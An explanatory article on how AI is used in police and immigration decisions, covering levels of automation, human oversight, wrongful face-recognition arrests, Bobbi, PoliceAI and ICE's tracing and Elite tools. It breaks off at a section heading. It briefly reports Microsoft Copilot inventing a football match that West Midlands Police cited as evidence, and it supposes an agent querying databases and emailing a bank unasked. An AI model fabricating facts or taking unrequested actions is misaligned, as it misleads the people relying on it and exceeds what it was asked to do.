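# AI in policing and immigration decisions: where it is used and how much it should be allowed to decide

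## What semi-autonomous means in a police or immigration case

Police forces and immigration authorities make very large numbers of decisions about whom to stop, whom to arrest, who may enter a country and who must leave it. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work for many of those decisions. Software compares faces with lists of wanted people, sorts visa applications into queues, summarizes case files and drafts letters. Much of it is *semi-autonomous*, meaning that it carries out one or more steps of a case without a person directing each step, but a person still has some say later. Police, regulators and researchers disagree about how much that human involvement is worth and how much of a case a machine should decide.

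The UK government factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) says that AI has no universal definition. It uses the term for any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and adds that such systems differ in how autonomous they are. The police uses it lists as promising include facial recognition, number-plate reading, sorting non-emergency calls, summarising case files and transcribing statements. Deciding to stop, arrest or charge someone is not on the list. The listed uses may still affect those decisions, depending on what happens in a case before anyone makes them.

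### Seven steps

A police or immigration case begins when a person or system first flags someone and ends when the state takes action affecting them. It has seven steps.

| Step | Question at this step | What software might produce |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is there anything here to look at? | A face found in a video frame; a flagged bank entry |
| Identify | Who or what is it? | A possible match with a stored record |
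| Rank | How soon and how closely should someone look? | A risk score; a place in a queue |
| Summarise or draft | What does the file contain? | A half-page summary; a draft letter |
| Recommend | What should happen? | "Refuse"; "stop and verify" |
| Decide | What will happen? | An outcome entered in the record |
| Act | How does it take effect? | A letter sent; a patrol dispatched |

Real cases skip steps, repeat them or run them out of order. Two invented ones show how they fit together.

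### A visa application

Nodira, a pharmacist from Tashkent, applies for a two-week visitor visa to attend her brother's wedding and uploads forty pages of documents. One program reads her bank statements and flags a deposit worth four months' salary, made nine days before she applied (detect). Another compares her fingerprints with older records and finds that the country she wants to visit refused her a visa in 2019 (identify). A third combines the flag, the old refusal and some facts about her into a score that puts her file in the higher-risk queue (rank). Sorting files into queues that get different speed or scrutiny is called *triage*. In this office, a caseworker must write a justification for a supervisor to grant a visa from the higher-risk queue, but not to refuse one.

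A language model then condenses the forty pages to half a page (summarise). The summary mentions a previous refusal and a large unexplained deposit, but leaves out page 31, a contract for the sale of Nodira's car for exactly the sum of the deposit. A suggestion to refuse appears below the summary, with a letter already drafted (recommend). The caseworker has thirty files to finish that day. He could open page 31 with one click, but he reads only the half page and presses "approve" to accept the suggestion (decide). The system emails the letter and stores the refusal, which the matching program will find the next time Nodira applies (act).

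Everything the caseworker received before he pressed the button was *decision support*, meaning a match, score, summary or recommendation for an officer to weigh before deciding. The refusal was an *adverse decision*, one that goes against the person concerned, as an arrest, detention or removal does. Nothing took effect until the caseworker approved it, so he was a *human in the loop*. If the office instead let the system issue visas to low-risk applicants while a supervisor watched and could halt the batch, she would be a *human on the loop*.

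A decision in which nobody has a real part is a *solely automated decision*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes this as processing without human intervention that has legal effects on someone or significantly affects them. Clicking through without reading hardly counts as "human intervention", so lawyers and regulators look for *meaningful human involvement*, meaning review by someone with the authority, information and time to reach a different result. For any human-in-the-loop arrangement, Wagner et al. (2025) similarly ask what options and data the person has, and how much time and liability. Nodira's caseworker has the authority and can find the information if he looks for it, but with thirty files a day he may well not have the time.

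### A street stop

Callum walks past a police van with a camera on its roof. Software finds the faces in each frame (detect), converts each face into a string of numbers and compares it with a watchlist of stored faces of people the police want to find (identify). The software gives each comparison a similarity score and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold that the force has chosen. Callum's face scores just above the threshold against a photograph of a different man, who failed to appear in court, so the alert is a *false positive*.

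Three alerts arrive within a minute, and the software ranks Callum's first because it has matched him to a wanted man whose record carries a warning for violence. An officer's handset summarises the match with two photographs side by side, a name and the line "wanted on warrant, has carried knives". Below that, it recommends "stop and verify identity". The officer has perhaps twenty seconds before Callum turns the corner. She notices that he looks shorter than the description, but decides to stop him anyway and then acts on that decision. If she dismissed her doubt because of the alert, that is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt.

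Unlike the caseworker, the officer can check evidence that no program has filtered. She can ask Callum his name and look at his driving licence, and the mistake will probably come out within minutes. But by then two officers who expect a knife have already stopped him. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, observes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system that picks out people for arrest and search can do harm before any human check, even if officers then let them go. The check in Nodira's case relied on filtered material but came before the harm, while Callum's came too late to spare him the stop.

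### Rules, trained models, language models and agents

A single case may pass through several kinds of software. *Fixed rules* are instructions written by a programmer, such as "return the application if the passport expires within six months". EDPS counts them among automated decision-making systems because they can automate a decision completely, even without AI. In England and Wales, central funding has helped 27 police forces use robotic process automation, software that repeats scripted clerical steps, according to the UK government factsheet. A *trained model*, such as one used for face matching, learns patterns from past examples, so there is no written rule to look up.

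A *language model* is a model trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. In a 2026 report on agentic AI, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists invented facts and confident wrong answers among the known faults of language models. An *AI agent* is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a given goal. Developers make one by connecting a language model to tools such as databases, memory and a web browser. Traditional software usually follows a fixed route to a result, while an agent may work out a new route for each case. Given Nodira's file, an agent might search her employer's website, query a second database and email her bank, even though the caseworker asked for none of these steps.

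Vendors use "agent" loosely. The ICO has seen it applied to plain chatbots with no outside tools. Biometric Update's *ICE's contracting trail shows the rise of automated immigration enforcement* describes a contract between US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and a company that advertised "bounty hunter AI agents". The trade outlet inferred from the contract and marketing that the product is an analytical tool that helps locate people and makes no arrest decisions, but ICE has published no technical specification that would confirm this. In May 2026, ICE's chief information officer told a conference that the agency used few agent features and had no plans to use more, as FedScoop's *ICE work with AI agents is minimal, CIO says* (2026) reports. Both accounts can be true if the company and the official mean different things by "agent". The label is less informative than which of the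 seven steps a product carries out and who can stop it at each.

### Why autonomy belongs to a step

Engineers had a scale for this long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled work under the sea. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the idea a second dimension. They split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set each function anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, whatever they do with the other three. For the choice of an action, the ten levels run roughly as follows:

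1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then goes ahead.
7. It goes ahead, then informs the person.
8. It informs the person only on request.
9. It informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
10. It does everything and takes no account of the person.

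The difference between levels 5 and 6 is the important one for police and immigration work. If the officer is busy or absent, a case waits at level 5 but goes ahead without them at level 6. "Human in the loop" means level 5 or below, and "human on the loop" means roughly levels 6 and 7.

The seven steps divide the same four functions more finely, and applying the ten levels to all of them is a stretch, but a useful one. The program that ranked Nodira's file operated at about level 8, because it moved the file and the caseworker could have found out why only by asking. The refusal itself was at level 5. In Callum's case, the face matching was near the top of the scale, since no officer chose which passers-by to compare, while the stop was at level 4. Rating either system at a single level would misdescribe most of what it did.

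A newer scale takes the single-number approach, for agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rate an agent by the role left to its user:

- An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent.
- A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a signature for something consequential.
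- An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of such scales, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous, so an officer is likely to hold one of the first four roles.

The main claim in Feng and colleagues' paper is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very able agent can still be required to ask before every action. They also separate autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to act at all. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day with nobody watching. Nodira's ranking program is similar. It can only write a number on a file, but it does so for every file that comes in.

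Feng and colleagues consider the operator level well suited to high-stakes expert work, where errors are costly and someone must answer for them, and the approver level to large volumes of lower-stakes choices. Arrests and visa refusals are clearly high-stakes. The authors' view is a judgement about design, not based on an experiment, and they leave open how to keep approvers from approving decisions without scrutiny.

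The scale has two gaps when applied to visa decisions or police stops. First, the "user" is the caseworker or officer, and the scale does not include the visa applicant or the person stopped. Second, an agent that asks for a signature before every refusal counts as approver-level, even if it alone chose which of forty pages to summarise. Rating each step separately would reveal that choice.

### Who decides and what settles the case

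Nodira's caseworker made the formal decision. His name is on the refusal, and a complaint or an appeal would treat it as his. But the summary, which left out page 31, largely determined the outcome. The caseworker's queue also contributed, because each grant meant extra paperwork.

A step settles a case, rather than just influencing it, when nobody at a later step is realistically going to reverse it. Influence alone is not a problem, since a correct fingerprint match should influence an officer. A summary can settle a case by controlling what the officer knows, and a ranking can do so by controlling how much time, suspicion or paperwork a file attracts, even though neither would appear as a decision on an organisation chart.

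EDPS argues that the output of decision-support software already contains smaller decisions, such as which data are relevant and what follows from them. If an officer accepts that output mainly because a machine produced it, EDPS considers the process effectively automated and borrows the term "quasi-automation" to describe it. Its police example is a tool that Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but, according to EDPS, frequently followed the tool.

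That account gives no *override rate*, the share of a system's recommendations that the responsible officer rejects or changes. Even with one, the Durham case would be hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean either that the tool is accurate or that officers are inattentive. The EDPS advises organisations to presume that a system is operating autonomously where staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and to build their oversight to match. It does not claim that every recommendation system is an automated decision-maker.

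Officials usually describe who formally makes the decision. Matthew Elliston, an assistant director at ICE, said the software his agency gets from the data-analysis company Palantir was "not telling us who to arrest" but was supplying leads, according to FedScoop. That may be accurate about the formal decision, but it leaves open how often officers arrest someone the software did not flag, and how often they look at a lead and drop it.

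The answer can also differ from one person to the next in the same office. Binns and Veale's *Is That Your Final Decision?* examines decisions that pass through several stages, some manual and some automated. One complication it raises is selective automation, in which human input may be adequate in general but missing for a subset of people. The office handling Nodira's application could show an inspector a hundred files that caseworkers had read in full. If those files came mostly from the low-risk queue, they would reveal very little about how the office handles applicants like her.

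## Where police use AI and who checks it

Most of the public evidence about police AI going wrong concerns face-recognition searches. People who were wrongly arrested have sued, and their lawsuits made internal records public. There is much less evidence about newer uses, such as drafting reports and answering enquiries, and for some of them nearly every figure comes from the company that sells the product.

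### From a face match to an arrest

A detective with a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera, uploads it to a search program. The program compares the face with a database of stored photographs and returns the most similar faces, usually with a similarity score for each. It thus performs two of the seven steps, identifying and ranking. Someone then picks a candidate from the list, and the match should carry about as much weight as an anonymous tip. The detective looks for evidence independent of the face, a prosecutor reviews the file, and a judge decides whether it shows *probable cause*, the reasonable grounds that US law requires for an arrest warrant.

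Three people, then, are supposed to check a match before it leads to an arrest. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined how often the first of them corroborated it. The reporters identified 75 US police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of those shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Records from 17 departments weren't detailed enough to show whether anyone had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23 departments, 15 had arrested people with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy. In one report, an officer called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

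Fifteen out of 23 is a share of departments, not of arrests, and a single such arrest seems to have been enough to put a department among the 15. These departments kept detailed records and handed them over, and nobody knows whether other departments do better or worse.

The case of Christopher Gatlin, which The Washington Post reconstructed from court records and body-camera video, shows how the checks can fail one after another. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform outside St. Louis. Months later, a detective uploaded a blurry still of one attacker, his face partly hidden by a hood and surgical mask, to a facial recognition program. The program's user manual called for a high-quality image, and the city's policy barred officers from using a result as the sole basis for a decision. The program searched more than 250,000 mug shots from the region and returned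 several candidates. The detective chose Gatlin, a 29-year-old with no apparent tie to the scene.

Officers then showed six photographs to the guard, who had told them that a brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack. He put Gatlin's picture on the discard pile and pointed to another man. After a second detective encouraged him to imagine the two men in stocking caps, the guard switched to Gatlin. That statement was the only evidence in the complaint, which said merely that Gatlin "has been identified". Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024, after a judge watched the video of the line-up and excluded the identification. A police report in the prosecutor's file had mentioned the video from the start, but nobody in the office had acted on this record of the faulty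 check.

Even a properly run line-up is weak corroboration of a face match. The program picked the candidate because he resembles the person in the image. A witness who saw that person then views the candidate among five men whom nobody chose for their resemblance, and finds him the most familiar, so the witness's identification mostly repeats the program's. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness error, told The Washington Post that police may in effect "trick" the witness this way. Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of the people arrested, attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups that followed a face match.

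In other cases, the only corroboration was an officer comparing the two photographs. That check has the same weakness, even when the person doing it is trained. A specialist image examiner for the state of Michigan picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of candidates for a watch theft in Detroit. She later explained under oath how well his lips, cheeks and facial hair matched the thief's. Williams was not the thief, and Detroit paid him $300,000.

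Police could usually have ended these cases quickly by checking other evidence, which required no expertise in face recognition. Yu and Wessler note that New York police arrested Trevis Williams even though he was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect, and that Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks for a robbery even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

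#### One match, two police departments

Two neighbouring police departments in North Dakota had the same face-recognition match to Angela Lipps but responded differently. In spring 2025 a woman used fake identity cards to defraud banks in Fargo and West Fargo. A search with Clearview AI, a commercial face-recognition service, matched her to Lipps, who lived some 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. West Fargo's police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, according to a lawsuit described in WRGA's *Grandmother sues after alleged AI facial recognition error* (2026), but a Fargo detective sought a nationwide warrant. US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025, and she stayed in custody until Christmas Eve, when prosecutors dropped the case after seeing bank records that placed her in Tennessee.

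Lipps alleges that the detective presented the match as a positive identification and never looked at her financial or travel records. Fargo denies this, denies breaking the law, and says its investigators also used other methods. But Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city conceded in a court filing that its police had no written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training in it. The city also stresses that other agencies ran the searches. West Fargo did have a policy against relying on a match alone, according to the complaint cited in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. The contrast between the two departments suggests that the policy made the difference but can't prove it, and St. Louis also had a policy, which did not help Gatlin.

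When a face-recognition match passes between organisations, information about how it was made also tends to get lost. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. According to Yu and Wessler, a bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a national mailing list, and someone on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from face-recognition software, but not who had run it or how. Police in two more counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's investigation, so they could not tell from the message that the identification rested on a stranger's face search.

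#### When the match is right

Better software would not have prevented every one of these arrests. An undercover officer in Jacksonville, Florida, posing as a 13-year-old girl, received photographs from a man trying to arrange sex. A face search led deputies to a supermarket manager named Nick. The photographs were of Nick, but the offender had taken them from his Facebook page. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes how deputies arrested him at work, a judge signed the warrant and prosecutors advanced the charges, all without the investigation that would have identified the owner of the account that sent the photographs. A court then ordered Nick to live apart from his children, the younger seven months old. He puts the cost to his family at $45,000.

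Something similar happened to Jason Vernau in Miami. The program correctly identified him in bank footage, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate cheque. In both cases the software identified the person correctly, and the police treated the match as if it proved that person had committed the crime.

#### How many wrongful arrests there have been

In September 2026, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, gave the latest count of known wrongful US arrests after a face match as "at least 16". Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* relays the figure from Fox News. The Washington Post had counted eight in January 2025.

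Published lists of wrongful arrests involving facial recognition differ. The ACLU's list, by Yu and Wessler, names 14 people, including Robert Dillon, a Floridian arrested over a crime 300 miles from his home. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* nevertheless counts him as the fifteenth case. The ACLU's list omits Vernau, whom the Post includes, and Nick. It also omits Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, whom Jacksonville deputies arrested over a stolen car, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. An entry in the AI Incident Database's *Wrongfully arrested individuals* adds a Nebraska man who alleges that a Kentucky detective relied on a match alone. Adding Vernau, Nick, Richardson and the Nebraska man to the ACLU's 14 gives 18, if one accepts the Nebraska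 man's account and includes the two arrests in which the match itself was correct.

Any count of wrongful arrests is a minimum. According to The Washington Post, police and prosecutors rarely tell the public when they have used these tools, and only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure. An ACLU lawyer told Fox News that some officers deliberately leave the search out of their notes. The count also gives no error rate (a later section covers the arithmetic). Clearview told potential investors that 3,100 US departments use its tools, but nobody has published how many searches they run or how many sound arrests result. Some searches do lead to sound arrests, as in the inquiry into the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, where federal investigators used face recognition alongside phone-location data and social media posts. That inquiry led to more than 1,200 convictions.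 The wrongful arrests still show that a detective, a prosecutor and a judge can all accept a match that nobody has checked.

### Alerts that reach officers directly

In the searches above, a detective investigating a crime decides to look for someone. With live systems, like the one in the van that Callum walked past, an officer first hears of a person when the software raises an alert.

New Orleans was the first US city known to have a live face-recognition network, NPR (2025) reported. A nonprofit called Project NOLA runs it, with more than 200 face-recognition cameras. For about two years the system sent possible matches straight to officers' phones through an app, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city* (2025). The first person to judge a match was therefore an officer who might already be on the way. The watchlist held roughly 250 people. It included both people wanted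 by police and people the nonprofit itself considered to be involved in violent crime, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Who Controls Live Facial Recognition?*, which summarises NPR's reporting.

The city council's ordinance allowed face recognition only after an incident and with a supervisor's approval, Biometric Update reports. Automatic alerts left no point at which a supervisor could approve a search before it ran. In April 2025, while the Washington Post was asking questions, the police chief ordered the alerts turned off until she could be certain that they complied with the law and police policy, according to Common Dreams. The cameras kept scanning, and Project NOLA's staff now receive the alerts and may pass them to the police. A person therefore reviews the alerts before they reach the police, but that person works for the organisation that helps to write the watchlist and is not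 a police supervisor. Agaro (2025) reported that by July 2025 the council was considering an ordinance to authorise live use.

City officials credit the network with helping to reduce crime, and it contributed to dozens of arrests. To measure how well officers checked its alerts, the police would also have to count the alerts officers dismissed and the stops that turned out to be mistakes.

Britain's Home Office is paying for 40 more live face-recognition units in England and Wales, which it says will triple capacity.

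#### A casino's alert in Reno

Some alerts come from private companies. In Reno, Nevada, in 2023, a casino's system matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned, and a police officer arrested him. Killinger was carrying a driving licence in his own name, but the officer suggested that someone at the state's licensing department might have conspired to give him a false one. This is probably the clearest example of automation bias in this section, because the officer explained away strong evidence against the match.

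The mistake was caught when a city attorney who could not confirm the match asked a detective, Monique Sheahan, to look again. She compared body-camera footage of the banned man with Killinger and saw two different people. Court records show that she was then ordered not to write a report of her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. If reviewers can't write down the errors they find, later officers can't learn from them. The casino's security director has testified that about 10% of its alerts were false. A former guard put the share nearer to half, but that figure is one man's recollection in a lawsuit.

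#### Predictions behind a traffic stop

The US Border Patrol goes further and flags people who don't match anyone on a wanted list. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the agency collects number-plate readings from roads across the country, and that an algorithm picks out vehicles whose routes look suspicious. Border Patrol units can then pass a vehicle's details to local police, who look for an ordinary reason to pull the driver over, such as speeding or failing to signal.

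Here the software detects and ranks, and an officer decides on the stop and carries it out. But the officer must be able to justify only the traffic offence, which may be genuine, and does not have to ask whether the prediction was sound. If the paperwork mentions only the missed signal, a driver, defence lawyer or auditor who reads it later will find a routine stop and no sign of an algorithm.

### Reports and evidence

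Police have begun using language models for desk work. Mark43, whose software more than 300 US public safety agencies use, sells one tool that drafts an officer's report from dispatch records and body-camera footage, and another that summarizes case files for investigators and supervisors. The company told the news service Stateline that dozens of agencies were using, testing or evaluating these features (*Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, The Spokesman-Review).

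Both tools do the summarising or drafting step, but they depend on different checks. The officer who reviews a drafted report was at the scene and can notice if the draft has the wrong man holding the bottle. A supervisor who reads a condensed case file wasn't there and, like the caseworker in Nodira's visa application, can find an omission only by opening the material that the summary was meant to save them from reading.

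Mark43's system keeps audit logs of AI-assisted activity, and California and Utah have passed laws requiring disclosure when AI helped write a report. A log can show that an officer used the tool and approved the text, but it is much harder to record whether the officer first checked the draft against the footage or their own memory. A detailed, fluent draft may also influence the officer's memory, making it a less reliable check on the draft.

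West Midlands Police in England cited a match that had never taken place when building a case for banning supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, from a game at Aston Villa in November 2025. The supposed match was between Maccabi and West Ham. The chief constable told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that the error had come from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. Copilot supplied one false item in a larger body of evidence and made no recommendation or decision, but officers put that item into a document that other people then relied on. Nobody had checked it against West Ham's past fixtures, which would have revealed the error.

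#### PoliceAI

In June 2026 the UK government launched PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million over three years to develop AI tools for police and spread their use in England and Wales. Its first large pilots will run in up to 10 forces during 2026–27 and help officers to "triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence", according to the government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. A phone or hard drive can hold far more than an investigator has time to read, so software will sort the contents and pick out what looks relevant.

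Of the three verbs, "disclose" matters most to a defendant, because prosecutors in England and Wales must give the defence any material that might undermine the prosecution's case or help the accused. If a phone holds 60,000 messages and one supports a suspect's alibi, the software might rank that message low and no officer might open it. Neither the prosecution nor the defence would then know it existed, even if an officer checked every message the software ranked highly. Someone has to sample the low-ranked messages to catch such errors, and the government's announcement sets no rule for how many to sample.

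The announcement's best example is a kidnapping case in which software went through 800 hours of footage in three hours, "producing an early guilty plea". This is a real gain, because an officer watching eight hours a day would need a hundred days, and time matters a great deal in a kidnapping. The plea meant that no trial court had to examine how the software chose its clips, so the case is better evidence that the software is fast than that it found all the relevant footage.

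The government promises independent tests of the models for accuracy and bias, and a public register of AI tools in policing, the first version of which is due by the autumn. It also plans to extend the evidence tools to every force in 2027. The pilots have not yet reported, so announcing a date now leaves the government little room to change course if the results are disappointing. Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026) lists further work on transcribing emergency calls and on triaging non-emergency calls "to the right responder". Triage ranks the calls, which has consequences for the callers placed last.

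### Agents

Bobbi is arguably the police system that comes closest to acting alone. Thames Valley Police and Hampshire & Isle of Wight Constabulary launched it in November 2025 to answer non-emergency enquiries from the public online. Its maker calls it the UK's first police AI agent, but it is more restricted than the agents described earlier. It draws on 91 approved articles, cannot reach the open internet and limits each answer to 350 words.

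Bobbi handles about 45% of contacts without any member of staff taking part, according to Salesforce's *"Bobbi" Six Months On* (2026), which calls these contacts "fully automated". It passes on the rest. According to eWeek's *UK Police Turn to AI Chatbots to Ease Demand on Non-Emergency Calls* (2025), Bobbi hands over a conversation when the person asks for a human or when it cannot help. It also checks for signs of danger. Salesforce describes a 16-year-old who could not risk a phone call while his father was making threats at home, so he typed to Bobbi. Bobbi flagged the risk to a supervisor and offered the boy a live chat with an operator, who sent officers.

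Bobbi's most serious decision is that a conversation does not need a human. Salesforce reports that Bobbi identifies at least one high-harm offence a day and, on average, two cases of violence against women and girls. To find the cases it missed, staff would have to read a sample of the conversations Bobbi closed by itself, and Salesforce gives no figures from any such check. Staffordshire Police planned a similar system that would divert callers when it detected keywords indicating risk, but a frightened caller may not use those keywords.

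Salesforce's volume figures are also unclear. It gives Bobbi's workload as 200 conversations a day and as "the equivalent of 14,000 citizen contacts annually". Two hundred a day is about 73,000 a year, and the 45% automated share of that is nearly 33,000, so 14,000 matches neither. Salesforce says the forces save 3,266 hours a year, which is 14 minutes for each of the 14,000 contacts, so that figure may count only contacts that staff would otherwise have handled. Senior officers from both forces praise Bobbi in the same article, but the figures come from the vendor.

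Investigators have been slower to adopt AI agents. Katie Noyes, the FBI's chief AI officer, said in May 2026 that her staff get "super excited" about agentic workflows "and then we come back to reality", according to FedScoop. She objected that the commercial tools, even some designed for government, are not transparent enough. This is a practical problem because investigators may have to explain in court how they found a lead.

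Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, has a more basic worry about what he calls "agentic policing". Police might one day load everything they hold on a case into a model and ask it for the most likely suspect. "We've never started with an answer and made people work backwards," he said in the Stateline article that The Spokesman-Review carried. Detectives in the face-recognition cases were already starting with a name and then looking for support, which the guard in St. Louis provided.

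### The steps that machines take alone

| Use | What software does before anyone looks | What a person should then check | Record of that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search after a crime | Compares faces and ranks candidates | Whether separate evidence ties the candidate to the crime | Often missing or too thin to assess |
| Live alerts, New Orleans | Scans passers-by and flags possible matches | Whether this is the listed person | Unclear |
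| Border Patrol predictions | Flags vehicles by their routes | Whether there are lawful grounds for a stop | The traffic offence, possibly without the prediction |
| Report drafting | Writes a first version | Whether it fits what happened | A log that an officer used the tool |
| Evidence triage, PoliceAI | Sorts digital material by relevance | What was brought forward, and ideally a sample of the rest | Pilots still running |
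| Bobbi | Answers, closes or hands over an enquiry | The conversations it hands over | Unclear |

AI systems now routinely detect, compare and rank by themselves, and they write first drafts. Risk-scoring tools such as Spain's VioGén, which rates the danger to victims of partner violence, also produce their scores before an officer considers them. Bobbi can act by itself, but only to answer enquiries. In every case here except traffic cameras, an officer still decided whether to stop or arrest someone.

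Software also rejects far more than it flags, and in most of these systems nobody checks what it rejects. Officers review the alert, top candidate or clip that the program selected, but not normally the wanted man the camera failed to recognise, the message ranked 40,000th on a phone, or the caller Bobbi didn't refer to a person.

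## Where immigration authorities use AI and who checks it

ICE, the US agency that arrests and deports people, uses AI mainly to find and identify people. The UK's Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, uses it to summarize what claimants say in interviews. Governments also have tools for other steps. ICE has a detention risk tool, and the Home Office has IPIC, which suggests cases for enforcement. Other tools automate travel permits and sort Canadian visa applications.

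The public knows less about the checks on AI in immigration than in policing. Someone police wrongly arrest can sue from home, but someone who has been deported may be thousands of miles away and never learn that software played a part. Much of the evidence comes from one lawsuit in Oregon and a series of parliamentary questions and freedom-of-information requests in Britain.

### Tracing people for ICE

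ICE now buys *skip tracing* on a large scale. Debt collectors have long paid for this service, which finds people through public records, commercial databases, online traces and sometimes surveillance outside their homes. The "bounty hunter AI agents" ICE buys from AI Solutions 87 are one small purchase among many. ICE has paid the company hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents*. The company advertises faster results in "finding persons of interest and mapping their entire network", so a search for one person also produces a list of relatives and associates.

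The chief information officer said in May 2026 that ICE makes little use of agent features. That is consistent with a contract of this size, since ICE plans to spend tens of millions of dollars on tracing. He was also presumably talking about ICE's own systems, while private contractors do much of the tracing.

ICE sends each contractor as many as 50,000 names a month, or about 2,400 every working day. The figure comes from an analysis by the American Immigration Council, a Washington nonprofit, described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE agents aren’t solely on the streets*. Contractors confirm addresses and take time-stamped photographs of homes and workplaces. They earn a bonus for verifying a person's location within one or two weeks.

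These visits are the closest thing to a check on the software. A contractor who goes to an address can discover that the person listed there has moved out. But contractors earn the bonus for confirming addresses quickly, and the council found no public information on how anyone vets the data or corrects mistakes. Confirming where someone lives also doesn't establish whether ICE has grounds to arrest them. Biometric Update warns that network mapping can add housemates and relatives who have done nothing wrong to an enforcement file, and the published accounts mention no one responsible for removing them.

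### Elite, a map of people

On October 30, 2025, ICE agents in Woodburn, Oregon, arrested a woman identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-. Her lawsuit, *M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley*, produced sworn testimony about a newer ICE app called Elite. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* suggests that ICE had never before disclosed in court that it used the app.

Elite, an app that one officer compared to Google Maps, plots people on a map of the United States if they have what officers call an "immigration nexus". Testimony established that this could mean little more than earlier contact with the immigration authorities, so the map could include people who had immigrated lawfully and since become US citizens. The judge also highlighted testimony that the app's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

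The Woodburn operation began when the Portland field office passed "intelligence" about an apartment complex to a team of agents. In a group chat, one agent called the site "target rich" because several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal record or an immigration nexus. Agents sent randomly chosen number plates to a colleague, who looked them up in a database. When a man got into a white van, the agents checked its plate, concluded that the registered owner was on a target list, and followed the van without confirming who was driving.

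An officer later photographed M-J-M-A- and searched for her face with Mobile Fortify, ICE's face-scanning app. The search returned a "similar person", but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned someone else. The same day, ICE sent her to a detention facility in Tacoma, Washington. It released her within a week after her lawyers went to court.

In Reno, a police officer believed a face match even though the man in front of him had a valid driving licence. The officer in Woodburn doubted the match, but that did not stop ICE from detaining the woman, so automation bias is a poor explanation of her arrest. Pressure to make arrests may be a better one, because another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight a day.

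The judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, granted a preliminary injunction on February 4, 2026 and explained his reasons on February 27. He found that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed farm workers lived, and that their claims about possible smuggling in the Woodburn stop were unfounded and pretextual. US law lets immigration agents arrest someone without a warrant only if that person is likely to escape before the agents can get one. The injunction requires the arresting agent to judge this for each person before the arrest. The government must also report every 30 days on warrantless arrests in Oregon and the facts behind them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

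In this preliminary ruling, the court found that the plaintiffs were likely to win. The government appealed on April 6. Its lawyers had argued that ICE's acting director already solved the problem with a January memo instructing agents to document the risk of escape each time, but Kasubhai doubted that agents on the street were following it.

The injunction also does not restrict Elite. ICE can still use Elite's map to choose an apartment complex, then watch it before dawn and look up the cars outside, provided that an agent makes the individual judgement before a warrantless arrest. That requirement is a real check on arrests, but it does not protect residents whom agents watch or follow because of a record that may be years out of date.

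### What an 80% success rate counts

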